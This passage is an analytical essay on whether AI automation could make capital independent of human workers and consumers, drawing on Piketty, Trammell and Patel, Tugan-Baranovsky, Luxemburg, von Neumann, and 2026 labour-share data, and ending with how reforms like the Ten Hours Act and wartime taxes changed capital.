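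### Piketty on the past and the future

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing unless governments redistribute heavily or a shock such as a major war intervenes. The rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so their wealth grows faster. But this can keep widening the income gap only if capital's share of income doesn't fall as capital accumulates.

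The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), they compare capital to water in a desert. The few people who own the oases can charge high prices, and any one of them can earn more by digging another. If they all keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, water becomes so cheap that the owners' combined income falls and everyone else benefits. On this view, capital accumulation has been self-correcting because every new machine has needed people to work with it.

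Their evidence includes a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, which gathered 2,419 estimates of the elasticity from 77 studies from 1961 to 2017. The review found robust support for the view that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the US economy. Comparisons between countries also support this view, since countries at the technological frontier with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares.

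Most innovation has aimed to save labour, which suggests that labour has been the scarce input. By contrast, in an economy with a hundred workers and a thousand robots of equal ability, making the robots 1 per cent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. The leading economies have also grown fairly steadily for centuries. If capital could already do without people, it could have multiplied on its own, and each improvement in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate.

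Piketty's contrary evidence came from Britain and France in the middle of the twentieth century. They had less capital relative to output than before or since, yet capital's share fell, whereas low substitutability should have made it rise. Trammell and Patel note that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. Rognlie (2014), in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital*, also finds that Piketty's inference wrongly assumed a constant real price of capital. Rising prices were the main reason the ratio of capital to income increased.

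Piketty says, in a passage quoted in Equitable Growth's *Afternoon Must-Read*, that an elasticity slightly above 1 would be enough to explain recent decades. But he finds other explanations more plausible, including the decline of unions, globalisation, and investors' ability to play countries off against one another. The formula leaves out these factors, which might weaken workers' bargaining power even while owners need workers as much as ever.

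According to Trammell and Patel, robots and computers will eventually be able to do all the work. Extra machines would then no longer need extra workers, so they would stay useful as they multiplied, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100 per cent. Trammell and Patel do not say when this will happen. The review of past estimates cannot settle the matter, because those estimates describe machines that needed operators.

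### Whether labour's share would fall to zero

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will make it easy to substitute capital for labour, but he doubts that labour will end up earning almost nothing. He distinguishes a rising capital share from one that reaches 100 per cent, which would require either that people have no comparative advantage in any task or that capital keep growing without limit relative to labour.

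Capital can grow without limit only if adding to it remains worthwhile. Machines wear out or become obsolete, and savers want a reward for waiting to spend their money, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. Once the return from another machine no longer covers both costs, investment only replaces the machines that are lost.

In the earlier formula, with an elasticity of 2, the yearly return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below about 12 per cent. If savers want 4 per cent and machines lose 5 per cent of their value each year, the return always exceeds the 9 per cent needed, so capital grows for ever and labour's share shrinks towards zero. But if machines lose 20 per cent a year, investors need a return of 24 per cent. Capital then stops growing at a little under four times its original level, and labour still gets about half of all income.

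Albrecht thinks rapid progress in AI makes the second case more likely, because a better chip next year reduces the value of this year's. He grants that progress could also have the opposite effect, since machines that build other machines might make replacements very cheap. He argues only that this effect would have to be strong enough to keep returns above the threshold at every level of capital. That seems a fair objection to treating a zero labour share as the natural result of easy substitution. But capital's share could still reach 60 or 70 per cent on the path he describes.

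Another objection is that people may want some things because a human being provides them, such as a live concert. Trammell takes this seriously in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines a consumer whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. But suppose L stays at 1 while machine-made goods become more plentiful. Labour gets about 12 per cent of spending when K is 2, 52 per cent when K is 5, and 99 per cent when K is 10. The consumer has so many machine-made goods that another hardly matters, while a human performance is as scarce as ever.

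Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, partly because other things besides labour will stay scarce. Natural resources are one example. Mining alone makes up 1.2 per cent of US output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 per cent. Spending on some machine-made goods may also keep rising because people compete over them. If the larger army nearly always wins, a government has reason to keep buying weapons however many it already has.

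Human services also take up the customer's time. If machines can offer a far better evening than a concert by human musicians, people might turn down the concert even if it were free. This is one way wages, and not only labour's share of income, could fall to zero. Trammell calls his case a collection of arguments of varying rigour, and much of it depends on guesses about what very rich people would enjoy.

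New jobs could also keep labour's share up. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that the share settles at about 40 per cent on the assumption that automation creates no new tasks for people, and at about 60 per cent on the assumption that new tasks balance those that machines take over.

Workers' power to refuse depends heavily on which jobs remain. If people earned most of their income as musicians and athletes, they might be well paid, but a strike would close the concert halls and leave the power stations, farms and armies running. A high labour share of income would then protect people much less than it did when they ran the factories.

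### Labour's share of American income

Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that labour's share had stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. The American figure is now well below that. Scheid (2026) gives averages of 62.4 per cent for the 1980s and 55.5 per cent since the start of 2020. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) cites Bureau of Labor Statistics figures of 63.9 per cent in early 2000, 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 per cent in the second, the lowest since the bureau's records began in 1947.

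Labour's share probably fell again in the third quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that labour cost per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 per cent, so the share must have dropped unless prices fell even faster. The Commerce Department instead measures workers' pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income. That share was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which it was below half.

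Not all of the fall in labour's share is the effect of AI. Scheid attributes some of the rise in productivity to AI, but Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, argues that the productivity gains behind the fall mostly came before the AI boom. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, traces them to a decade of ordinary automation, restraint in hiring, and investment. GDN Online also mentions weaker unions and the movement of factories abroad, much as Piketty did. Daco thinks labour's share could keep falling, and does not see 50 per cent as a special threshold.

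Labour's share is also a poor measure of how much owners depend on workers. In Marx's example of a cotton mill, the owner spent 24 shillings on cotton and wear on equipment and sold the yarn for 30. The spinner got 3 of the remaining 6 shillings, so labour's share was 50 per cent, but without him there would have been no yarn. A low share can mean that workers are easy to do without, but it can also mean that they are indispensable and badly organised. To tell which is true, we need to know what would stop if they left.

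### What AI still needs people to do

Much AI development would stop without human workers. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). That figure doesn't measure how much work people do, because an engineer who spends a minute correcting a plan counts the same as one who spends a week on it. If AI needs less help with each change, the lab could employ far fewer engineers long before the share of changes involving a human fell much.

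The wider labour market shows no general replacement of people either. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reports that US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, though hiring had stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is a little over one job in a thousand. The count may include cuts that companies would have made anyway, but it also misses people whom firms never hired because AI was doing the work.

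Capital also still needs people for physical work. The future Trammell and Patel describe requires advanced robots as well as clever software, and for now the AI boom is creating work for people in construction. The same Goldman analysis estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend. If robots could do most of this work at a competitive price, construction firms would have little reason to hire so many people.

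The machines in the data centres also depend on people in other countries. Roytburg reports that US net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year until 2023. An American company that replaces its office staff with AI may therefore rely less on its own employees and more on workers in foreign chip and server factories, who do not appear in American labour statistics.

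Electricity is also in short supply. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the International Energy Agency finds that delays in connecting data centres to the grid are slowing their growth, as are shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. These bottlenecks give some workers considerable power. If the technicians who package chips or the electricians who connect data centres refused to work, they could delay the expansion of AI until they could be replaced. But they are a small part of the workforce, and paying a few indispensable trades to cooperate is much cheaper than paying every worker to do so.

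## Whether an economy can run without human consumers

Many people think capital will always need people, because it depends on them as buyers as well as workers. A factory run by robots still needs customers, and people without wages can't buy much. On this view, owners who replaced all their workers would ruin themselves.

Consumers buy most of what rich countries produce. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of US output, and the national accounts for 2024 give about 68 per cent, with private investment and government purchases each a little over a sixth. But these figures only show who buys things now, and they vary between countries. Chinese households have consumed around 40 per cent of their country's output or less since about 2005, and China's economy has grown quickly, although foreign consumers bought part of the remaining output.

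The argument also gives no single firm a reason to keep its workers. In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff (2025) repeats the familiar story that Henry Ford understood his workers had to earn enough to buy a Ford. Suppose a carmaker raises a worker's pay by £100 and he spends £10 of it on the firm's cars. The firm loses at least £90, most of which goes to grocers and landlords. All the country's firms together might get most of the money back, but each does better if the others pay the high wages. Competition could therefore impoverish consumers even if capital as a whole needs them, just as it led the two dye works to pollute the river between them.

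### Coal and iron for more coal and iron

Long before AI, economists were arguing about whether capital as a whole needs consumers. Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, began to develop the case that it does not in 1894. Rosa Luxemburg, in *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), quotes his claim that capitalist production creates its own market, so that total demand can grow even while total consumption falls.

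To illustrate his reasoning, suppose a mill owner dismisses workers who cost him £100 a year and spends the £100 on a machine, coal and oil. Grocers lose £100 of sales, but the sellers of machines, coal and oil gain £100, so total demand is unchanged. It is also unchanged if the owner spends £100 on spindles instead of wine. Tugan-Baranovsky concluded that goods would go unsold only if industries grew in the wrong proportions, for example if there was too much coal for the amount of iron.

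Tugan-Baranovsky took this to an extreme in a passage that Bukharin (1925) quotes in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*. He imagined machines replacing every worker except one, who keeps them all running and uses them to make new machines and goods for the capitalists. If the capitalists then choose to consume less, industry produces coal and iron to produce more coal and iron, until the minerals run out. He admitted that this might sound like utter nonsense but insisted it was true.

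Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German Marxist, called his picture of the economy an "untiring merry-go-round in thin air." She accepted that the sums worked on paper, but asked for whose sake capitalists keep expanding production if they do not consume their growing profits. She ruled out the workers, because she saw their consumption as a consequence of expansion, not its purpose. She concluded that capital needs buyers from outside the capitalist system, such as peasants and people in the colonies.

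The Bolshevik economist Nikolai Bukharin thought Luxemburg was wrong about this, but he also called Tugan-Baranovsky's belief absurd. If coal and iron served only to produce more coal and iron, he wrote, the one remaining worker might as well sit idle all day. Real machines have particular uses. More looms eventually mean more cloth, and if nobody can afford the cloth, the crash in the cloth industry will spread to the makers of looms. A long chain of suppliers can hide this connection. Karl Kautsky, whom Luxemburg quotes, pointed out that hundreds of firms might contribute to a single shirt, including the makers of the rails and steam engines that bring the cotton to port.

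Bukharin's point about looms is a good reason to doubt that an economy can grow smoothly while it still makes cloth for people who cannot buy it. His joke about the ceiling shows only that an economy of coal and iron would be useless to people, not that it would be impossible.

Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg disagree mostly about why firms invest. She assumed that expansion must ultimately serve somebody, while he assumed that a firm will expand whenever it can sell to other firms, even if the process as a whole serves no one. Marx's account of competition supports him on this, since a mill owner buys faster spindles to avoid being undercut, without considering what the growth of all mills is for. But the owner still has to expect someone to buy his yarn. If firms stop expecting orders from one another, they stop placing them, and Tugan-Baranovsky's calculations don't rule that out.

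### People as a cost of production

The mathematician John von Neumann later gave an exact description of an economy that expands without consumers in the usual sense. His model, published in 1937, is a list of processes, each of which uses up some goods and produces others. Suppose process 1 uses an amount a₁ of steel and produces b₁, process 2 uses a₂ and produces b₂, and so on, and the economy runs them at levels x₁, x₂ and so on. The economy can grow by a factor α each period if

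b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … ≥ α(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)

holds for steel and also for every other good. In words, the economy must produce at least α times as much of each good as it uses up. Von Neumann showed that there is a highest possible α, and that at suitable prices the return on investment equals the rate of growth.

Human consumption enters von Neumann's model only as an input. Production uses up workers' food and clothing just as a steam engine uses up coal, and owners reinvest everything else. The economy can therefore be profitable even though nobody consumes the profits. But von Neumann assumed that labour and natural resources were unlimited, and he did not try to explain why owners would reinvest everything.

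Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes a very small economy that needs no human consumers. One company makes mining robots out of steel, and another uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment, so both could keep expanding even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander gives no quantities, so the numbers in this example of the loop are invented. Suppose a robot mines enough for 3 tonnes of steel in a year and then wears out, and a new robot takes 2 tonnes to build. A hundred robots produce 300 tonnes, enough for 150 new robots. The number of robots grows by 50 per cent a year, so after ten years there are about 58 times as many. An owner who starts with robots worth 200 tonnes of steel has 300 tonnes a year later, a profit of 50 per cent, without selling anything to a consumer.

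Now suppose people take some of the steel for cars and saucepans.

| Tonnes people take per robot | Tonnes left for new robots | Yearly growth | Robots after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.5 times | about 5,770 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 times | about 930 |
| 1 | 2 | none | 100 |

If people took more than 1 tonne per robot, the stock of robots would shrink. Their consumption does not help keep production going, and every tonne they take slows it.

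If, however, the people receiving the steel repaired the robots, and mining stopped without them, their half tonne would be a necessary input, like the food in von Neumann's model. But if a machine could do the repairs for a tenth of a tonne per robot, the economy would grow by a factor of 1.45 a year instead of 1.25. Unless people in such an economy had some other claim on the steel, their consumption would be secure only while they kept their work.

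A real economy would need loops of thousands of goods, including chips, power stations and the machines that make them. Alexander says he does not know enough to judge whether a self-sustaining economy could form such a loop. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a possible one. If AI and dextrous robots could replace almost all skilled human labour, the industrial base could double many times without running short of workers. Ore, land and energy would still limit growth, as Tugan-Baranovsky recognised.

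### Growth without workers' savings

Workers save as well as spend, and some of their savings fund investment in machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could fund itself without workers' savings. Their model treats AI as artificial labour, which does a worker's job but which investors can own and multiply like machinery. "Automation breakaway" is the point at which savings from the income of machines and artificial labour cover all the investment that further automation needs.

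Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to the owners of machines and AI and 40 to workers. The owners save half their income, or 30, but the next stage of automation costs 32, so 2 must come from workers' savings. That stage reduces output to 98 but raises the owners' income to 68, so they now save 34. If the following stage costs 33, they can pay for it alone, even though the economy produces less than before.

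Edhan and Hellman prove that this can happen in their model. A shift of income towards owners can strengthen breakaway even when automation lowers output. They also find that an investor who expects wages to decline may start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. But their result answers only part of the objection about consumers, because being able to pay for a machine does not guarantee that anyone will want what it makes.

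### How human demand could drop out

Alexander himself doubts that an economy would abandon human demand. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones could sell to other companies, but each exists because somebody further down the chain wanted something. Nobody wants companies that endlessly trade steel and robots with each other, so nobody would pay to start such a loop, except by accident. He also thinks people would remain the final shareholders, though he is less sure of this.

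Alexander suggests that the chain could fail if each layer of companies slightly misses what the layer below it wants. With a hundred layers between a mine and the people it ultimately serves, the mine could end up serving a purpose quite unlike theirs. If each layer passed on 99 per cent of what people wanted, about 37 per cent would survive a hundred layers, and at 95 per cent, less than 1 per cent would. His real example is a proposal to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic, though he cannot say which human need the platforms would serve.

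Payment corrects some of this drift. If the mine's steel is useless for cars, the carmaker stops buying it, and the steelmaker has to change or close. Drift becomes hard to reverse when distant companies can survive on one another's orders, because the mine then still has income when people stop buying cars. So drift defeats Alexander's objection only if it produces something like the steel and robot loop, whose companies control enough money to keep trading when human customers leave.

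Someone might also start a loop on purpose. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. This does not worry Alexander much, because if the charity held 0.1 per cent of the money, people's preferences would still guide the other 99.9 per cent.

That share need not stay small, though. Suppose a fund reinvests everything in the steel and robot loop and grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, while the holdings of people who consume half a tonne per robot grow by a factor of 1.25. The fund would have a competitive advantage because it consumes nothing. If it started with 0.1 per cent of the total, it would catch up with everybody else combined in about 38 years. At more ordinary growth rates of 5 and 3 per cent, catching up would take about 360 years, which would give people far more time to tax the fund or shut it down.

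### Rich owners and states as customers

An economy could also run with few human consumers long before it could run with none. One of Alexander's readers, Graeme, objected that AI might replace managers and investors but not the world's seven billion consumers. He then conceded that even if nearly all of them became economically obsolete, a few million extremely rich people would remain. Their luxury goods and large building projects could use a great deal of steel.

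Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, cites estimates that the top fifth of American earners already account for 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending. Chen treats this concentration as a danger to the economy because many of these earners are well-paid employees, such as lawyers and programmers, whose work AI can increasingly do. The concentration suggests that firms could prosper while selling little to most people, but if AI displaced these employees, rich owners would have to replace their spending as well as that of mass consumers.

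A state can buy what consumers do not. In *Russia*, the Trotskyist writer Tony Cliff quotes Bukharin's description of an economy run as a single capitalist trust. Its planners fix demand in advance, so ordinary people can be poor without causing a general glut. If the planners produce too many consumer goods for workers, they can hand out the surplus or destroy it. Bukharin expected such an economy to grow rather slowly because it would exist to satisfy a small number of capitalists, and Cliff expected it to almost stagnate.

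Rivalry between states would make stagnation less likely, because governments in an arms race keep buying weapons. Their orders could keep mines and factories busy even if most citizens had little to spend. The buyers would still be human institutions, though they would not be buying for human comfort.

### When each firm's layoffs cut other firms' sales

A shift from consumers to other buyers could still go badly if consumers lost their wages before other buyers spent more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry in which every firm can see this danger and still automates too much.

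In a hypothetical industry, seven firms pay workers £100 for each job, and AI could do each job for £30. A dismissed worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay from new work or benefits, so his income falls by £70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each dismissal costs the industry £35 in sales. The firm that dismissed him saves £70 but bears only a seventh of the lost sales, or £5.

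Installing the AI also costs each firm from almost nothing for the easiest job to £100 for the hardest. A firm keeps automating until the next job would cost £65 to automate, by which point it has replaced 65 per cent of its workers. If the seven firms acted together, they would count the full £35 loss and stop at 35 per cent. A monopolist would do the same, since it would bear the whole loss itself. Acting separately, the seven firms add about £1.60 to their profit for each original job, compared with about £6.10 if they acted together.

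In this example the firms still gain a little from automating. If dismissals reduced the industry's sales by more than they saved in wages, and AI cost nothing to install, every firm would automate completely and end up worse off than if none had. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that more competition increases this excess automation, as does AI that produces more than the workers it replaces.

The model covers only one industry over one period, and its basic version assumes that owners spend none of their income on the industry's products. If they spend part of their profits there, the excess shrinks but usually does not disappear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the sign to look for would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs, and that this would require faster and larger job losses than had occurred when they wrote.

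Brian Albrecht, the economist who doubted that labour's share would fall to zero, also rejects the idea that demand must collapse. In Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026), he responds to a scenario by the investment analysts Citrini Research in which AI causes a crisis in 2028 and produces "Ghost GDP," output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Albrecht replies that every dollar of output is somebody's income. If workers receive less, owners receive more, which they either spend on consumption or save, and their savings fund investment such as data centres. He adds that prices fall as production becomes cheaper, so the same money buys more.

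Albrecht is right that output cannot vanish after somebody has paid for it. But if owners try to save more than firms want to invest, firms cut production until income has fallen to match spending. Every dollar of output is still somebody's income, but total output and income are both lower. His reply also weakens the hope that capital needs mass consumers, because if owners' purchases and investment can replace workers' spending, owners can prosper without workers as customers.

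### A slump is not an economy without consumers

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, describe both outcomes in a single model. In it, workers spend everything they earn, while owners spend less of any extra income because they like to hold wealth. Automation raises owners' share of income from 40 to 43 per cent and lets the economy produce 10 per cent more in the long run. Which outcome occurs depends largely on what the central bank does. The table shows the long-run incomes implied by these figures.

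| | Before automation | Interest rate held fixed | Full employment maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |

If the central bank holds the interest rate fixed, spending falls and firms have no reason to buy extra machines. Output drops by about 7 per cent even though the economy has become more productive. Workers lose most, but owners also miss out on the increase of nearly a fifth they would have received at full employment. Owners, and any government that depends on their profits, therefore have a strong reason to want the slump to end.

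Ending it does not require people to consume more straight away. If the central bank keeps everybody employed, output rises from the start because firms invest more, even while consumption falls. Workers' consumption overtakes its old level only later, once there are more machines. For a while, demand grows while consumption shrinks, as Tugan-Baranovsky said it could, because firms can get the orders they need from other firms.

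Fornaro and Wolf do not predict which outcome will happen. They warn that a central bank that supports employment may cause inflation at first and may later be unable to cut interest rates far enough. Chen similarly presents a spiral of layoffs and falling demand as a stress test, not a forecast. He finds that the spiral could become explosive if AI improves quickly enough and new jobs appear too slowly. However, one formula in his proof seems to imply that faster displacement makes the economy more stable.

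A slump would therefore be poor evidence that capital can never do without consumers, because other buyers might not have replaced them yet. Owners who want their customers back could become temporary allies of workers. They would have less reason to help if machines, rich households and governments were already buying everything the factories could make.

### AI agents as buyers

Rushkoff suggests that AI systems could replace the missing consumers. In his scenario, agents earn digital currency by doing jobs for companies and spend it on energy, memory, network access and processing power. He argues that the owners of technology companies would not care whether their customers were people, as long as the customers paid. He gives no figures for what agents buy and doubts that current technology will bring the scenario about.

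Whether an AI agent counts as a consumer depends on whose money it spends. If it books a holiday for a family, the family is still the consumer. If it rents computing power to finish a report for an insurance company, that is a business cost, which the insurer's customers ultimately pay. A million agents doing this kind of work would place many orders, but the economy would still depend on people.

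An agent that kept its earnings and decided how to spend them would be a new kind of customer, but somebody would have to pay for its work. If people paid, it would still depend on them. But if its customers were other agents that earned their money in the same way, the agents would form a loop like Alexander's, with computing power in place of steel. They would only need to earn more from computing power than it cost, and would not need to enjoy anything they bought.

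Much of the demand AI creates today comes from companies and people. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, identifies two ways AI might be supporting the US economy. Shareholders spend more when hopes for AI raise share prices, and firms place large orders for data centres, servers and research. Both depend on investors expecting future profits. Albrecht quotes the economist Steinberg, who says investing in AI makes sense only if there is income to buy what the AI produces. This is close to Luxemburg's question to Tugan-Baranovsky. For now, the expected income comes largely from people and from businesses that serve them.

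That could change even as people grew richer. Suppose US consumer spending starts at 68 per cent of output and grows by 1 per cent a year, while all other spending grows by 8 per cent. After thirty years, people would consume about a third more, but their purchases would make up only 22 per cent of output. Factories would be busy and profits could be high, so it would not look like a slump. But a boycott by every consumer would threaten less than a quarter of all sales, down from about two-thirds at the start.

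## How politics has changed capital and whether it could change AI

People whose work and purchases no longer matter much to owners may still have votes. Governments have used the law to change capital, often against its owners' wishes, which raises the questions of how they did it and whether the same methods would work on AI.

### Three changes that owners opposed

In the 1830s, a British textile mill could keep its adult workers at the machines for as long as they would stay. An act of 1844 limited women and teenagers to twelve hours a day, and the Ten Hours Act of 1847 lowered the limit to ten hours, starting in May 1848. The Act did not mention adult men, but most mills could not run without women and teenagers, so the men usually went home too.

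The economist Nassau Senior warned in 1837 that a mill earned its whole net profit in the last hour of the day. Marx replied that a mill that closes earlier also uses less cotton. In his example, a mill owner spends 27 shillings on a spinner's twelve-hour day and sells the yarn for 30. In ten hours the spinner uses a sixth less cotton and wears out the spindle a sixth less, so the owner spends about 23 shillings and sells the yarn for 25. His profit falls from 3 shillings to 2, even if he pays the same wage for the shorter day. A real owner would have lost more, because he also had to pay for a building, but Senior's prediction was still badly wrong. British mills' use of raw cotton rose from around 590 million lb in 1850 to more than a billion in 1860.

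Some mill owners resisted at first by staggering shifts so that inspectors could not tell how long anyone had worked, and in 1850 a court ruled that this was legal. Parliament then fixed the hours between which women and teenagers could work, but in return it gave the owners an extra half-hour of work on weekdays.

The law could bind every firm in a trade, which a well-meaning owner could not do. Marx mentions 26 pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood's, that asked Parliament in 1863 to limit working hours in their trade because competition prevented any of them from doing it alone. They faced the same problem as the owner of the cleaner dye works, and a limit that also applied to their rivals would have solved it.

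Taxes changed capital on a larger scale. The top rate of American income tax was 7 per cent in 1913, 77 per cent in 1918 and 94 per cent in 1944, and it stayed at about 91 per cent for most of the 1950s. Few people paid rates that high on their whole income, partly because the tax on capital gains was only 25 per cent. But Piketty's figures show that the richest 1 per cent of Britons owned about 70 per cent of the country's wealth in 1910 and only a little over 20 per cent in the 1970s. Before the First World War, taxes took less than a tenth of national income in the rich countries. By the 1980s they took about 30 per cent in the United States, 40 per cent in Britain and more than half in Sweden, and much of the money went on pensions, schools and health care. Western Europe's economies grew unusually fast in the middle of this period. Postwar rebuilding accounts for some of that growth,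 but high taxes clearly did not prevent it.

Governments have also abolished one kind of capital. In 1860, American slaveholders owned nearly four million people, whose market value exceeded that of all the country's railways and factories. The United States freed them without compensating the owners, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 soldiers. By 1880 the South was growing more cotton than before the war. Sharecroppers, many of them formerly enslaved, grew much of it, and they owed part of the crop to a landlord and were often in debt to a merchant.

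In all three cases, capital kept expanding under new rules. Revolutionary governments in Russia and China went further and took over nearly all private industry. An enormous number of people died in the process, and both countries later brought back private capital. Reforms can also be undone, as in the United States, where the top rate of income tax had fallen to 28 per cent by 1988.

### Why markets punish reform

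The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that markets made reforms like these much harder than they looked. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises his 1982 argument. A government cannot order people to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. If it doubles the minimum wage overnight, some employers dismiss staff, others cancel their plans, and the government faces higher unemployment at the next election. The employers need not be trying to punish anyone. Investment fell in the same way after the imaginary profits tax. Governments' need to keep investors willing to invest, which political scientists call structural dependence, limits policy even without lobbying.

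Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's ideas to the car factory that Tesla opened in the German state of Brandenburg in 2022. Brandenburg had an annual output of about €74 billion, and Tesla was investing about €5 billion in the car plant alone, with 12,000 jobs to begin with. The authorities had to allow the clearing of 300 hectares of forest, build roads, move a railway station two kilometres and find water in the driest region of Germany. Other German states would gladly have taken the factory. But Brandenburg did not give way on everything. Environmental tests and residents' appeals held up the final permit, and production began months later than Tesla had planned.

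Business leaders can also threaten governments with the harm that businesses cause when they leave or stop investing. According to Good Authority, Jacob Wallenberg, Sweden's leading industrialist, warned before an election that entrepreneurs might leave the country. In Chile, a government gave up core parts of a tax bill meant to pay for education. According to Duck of Minerva's *Structural Power in Latin America*, a student leader complained that business had predicted a slowdown that it would itself cause by not investing, and called this "a kind of negotiating position that is disgraceful for a democracy."

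Threats like these are harder to judge than an ordinary market reaction. Blokland notes that Lindblom himself thought executives had a lot of freedom to choose where to build and which technology to use. So an executive who says a tax will force him to leave may have a choice, and he may be bluffing. Parliament would not have passed the Ten Hours Act if it had believed every such warning.

*Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (Przeworski and Wallerstein, 1988) used a formal model to test whether governments are this constrained. It found that almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment, provided that the right taxes and transfers are already in place. The clearest example is a tax that falls only on profits that owners take out and spend.

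Suppose an owner has £100 of profit. She can spend it now, or invest it at 10 per cent and spend the proceeds next year. The table shows how much she could spend, after tax, in each case.

| Tax this year | Tax next year | If she spends now | If she invests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | £100 | £110 |
| 50% | 50% | £50 | £55 |
| None | 50% | £100 | £55 |

In the first two rows, waiting a year gets her 10 per cent more, so the tax makes her poorer without making investment any less worthwhile. In general, what she gets by waiting, divided by what she gets by spending now, is

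(1 + r)(1 − t₁) / (1 − t₀)

where r is the return on investment, t₀ is this year's tax rate and t₁ is next year's. If the two rates are equal, they cancel out. This is different from the earlier profits tax, which also fell on profits that the owner reinvested.

The last row shows that an owner who expects the tax next year still does much better by spending now. Even if she thinks the chance of it is only 40 per cent, investing will leave her with £88 on average, against £100 if she spends the money at once. Investment can therefore fall while the tax is only a proposal, even if it never becomes law. The party proposing it may take the blame for a slump before anyone has seen the benefits.

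François Mitterrand's government in France ran into similar trouble. It took office in 1981, raised wages and benefits, and nationalised the big banks and several industrial groups. Money left the country, inflation stayed high, and after three devaluations of the franc the government turned to austerity in 1983. Yet the 39-hour week and the fifth week of paid holiday, both introduced in 1982, stayed in place.

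The tax on spent profits also works less well if the owner can move abroad and spend them there. Governments in the 1950s limited how much money people could take out of the country, which probably helped keep taxes high. Trammell and Patel conclude that if AI makes capital a full substitute for labour, only a global progressive tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

Politics can change capital, but it is plausible that reform is expensive, that much of the expense comes early, and that it rises when capital can easily leave. To get reforms through anyway, people seem to have needed a way to make inaction even more expensive.

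### What gave reformers their leverage

Votes alone cannot explain the Ten Hours Act, since fewer than one in five British men could vote in 1847 and hardly any mill workers could. The workers had organised for years, and the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote, had frightened the government. The workers also had allies in Parliament because the elite was divided, which made reform easier to win. Many Tory landowners were furious with the manufacturers, who had just won the repeal of the tariffs on imported grain, and some supported the Act partly out of revenge.

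The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites shared power mainly because of the threat of revolt. Their argument depends on poor people seldom being able to organise one. Suppose they can do so in one year out of five. In that year the rich offer them 20 to stay at home, but in the other four years the rich have no reason to pay, so the poor get an average of 4 a year. If a revolution would be worth 10 a year to them, the offer isn't enough, and they have no reason to believe a promise to keep paying. Giving them the vote is more believable because they can also use it in quiet years. Acemoglu and Robinson apply this to Britain, where the Reform Act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate after a period of unrest. Historians have also attributed the act to competition between the parties, each of which hoped to win over the new voters.

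In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries and found that democracy alone did little to raise top tax rates. Rates rose most in countries that conscripted huge armies for the world wars. When the state forced poor men to fight while factory owners earned wartime profits, it became much easier to argue that the rich should give up their wealth in return. This fits the American top rate, which rose elevenfold between 1913 and 1918. Sweden fits less well, because it stayed neutral in both wars and still built one of the world's largest welfare states. Strong unions and decades of Social Democratic government seem to have mattered more there.

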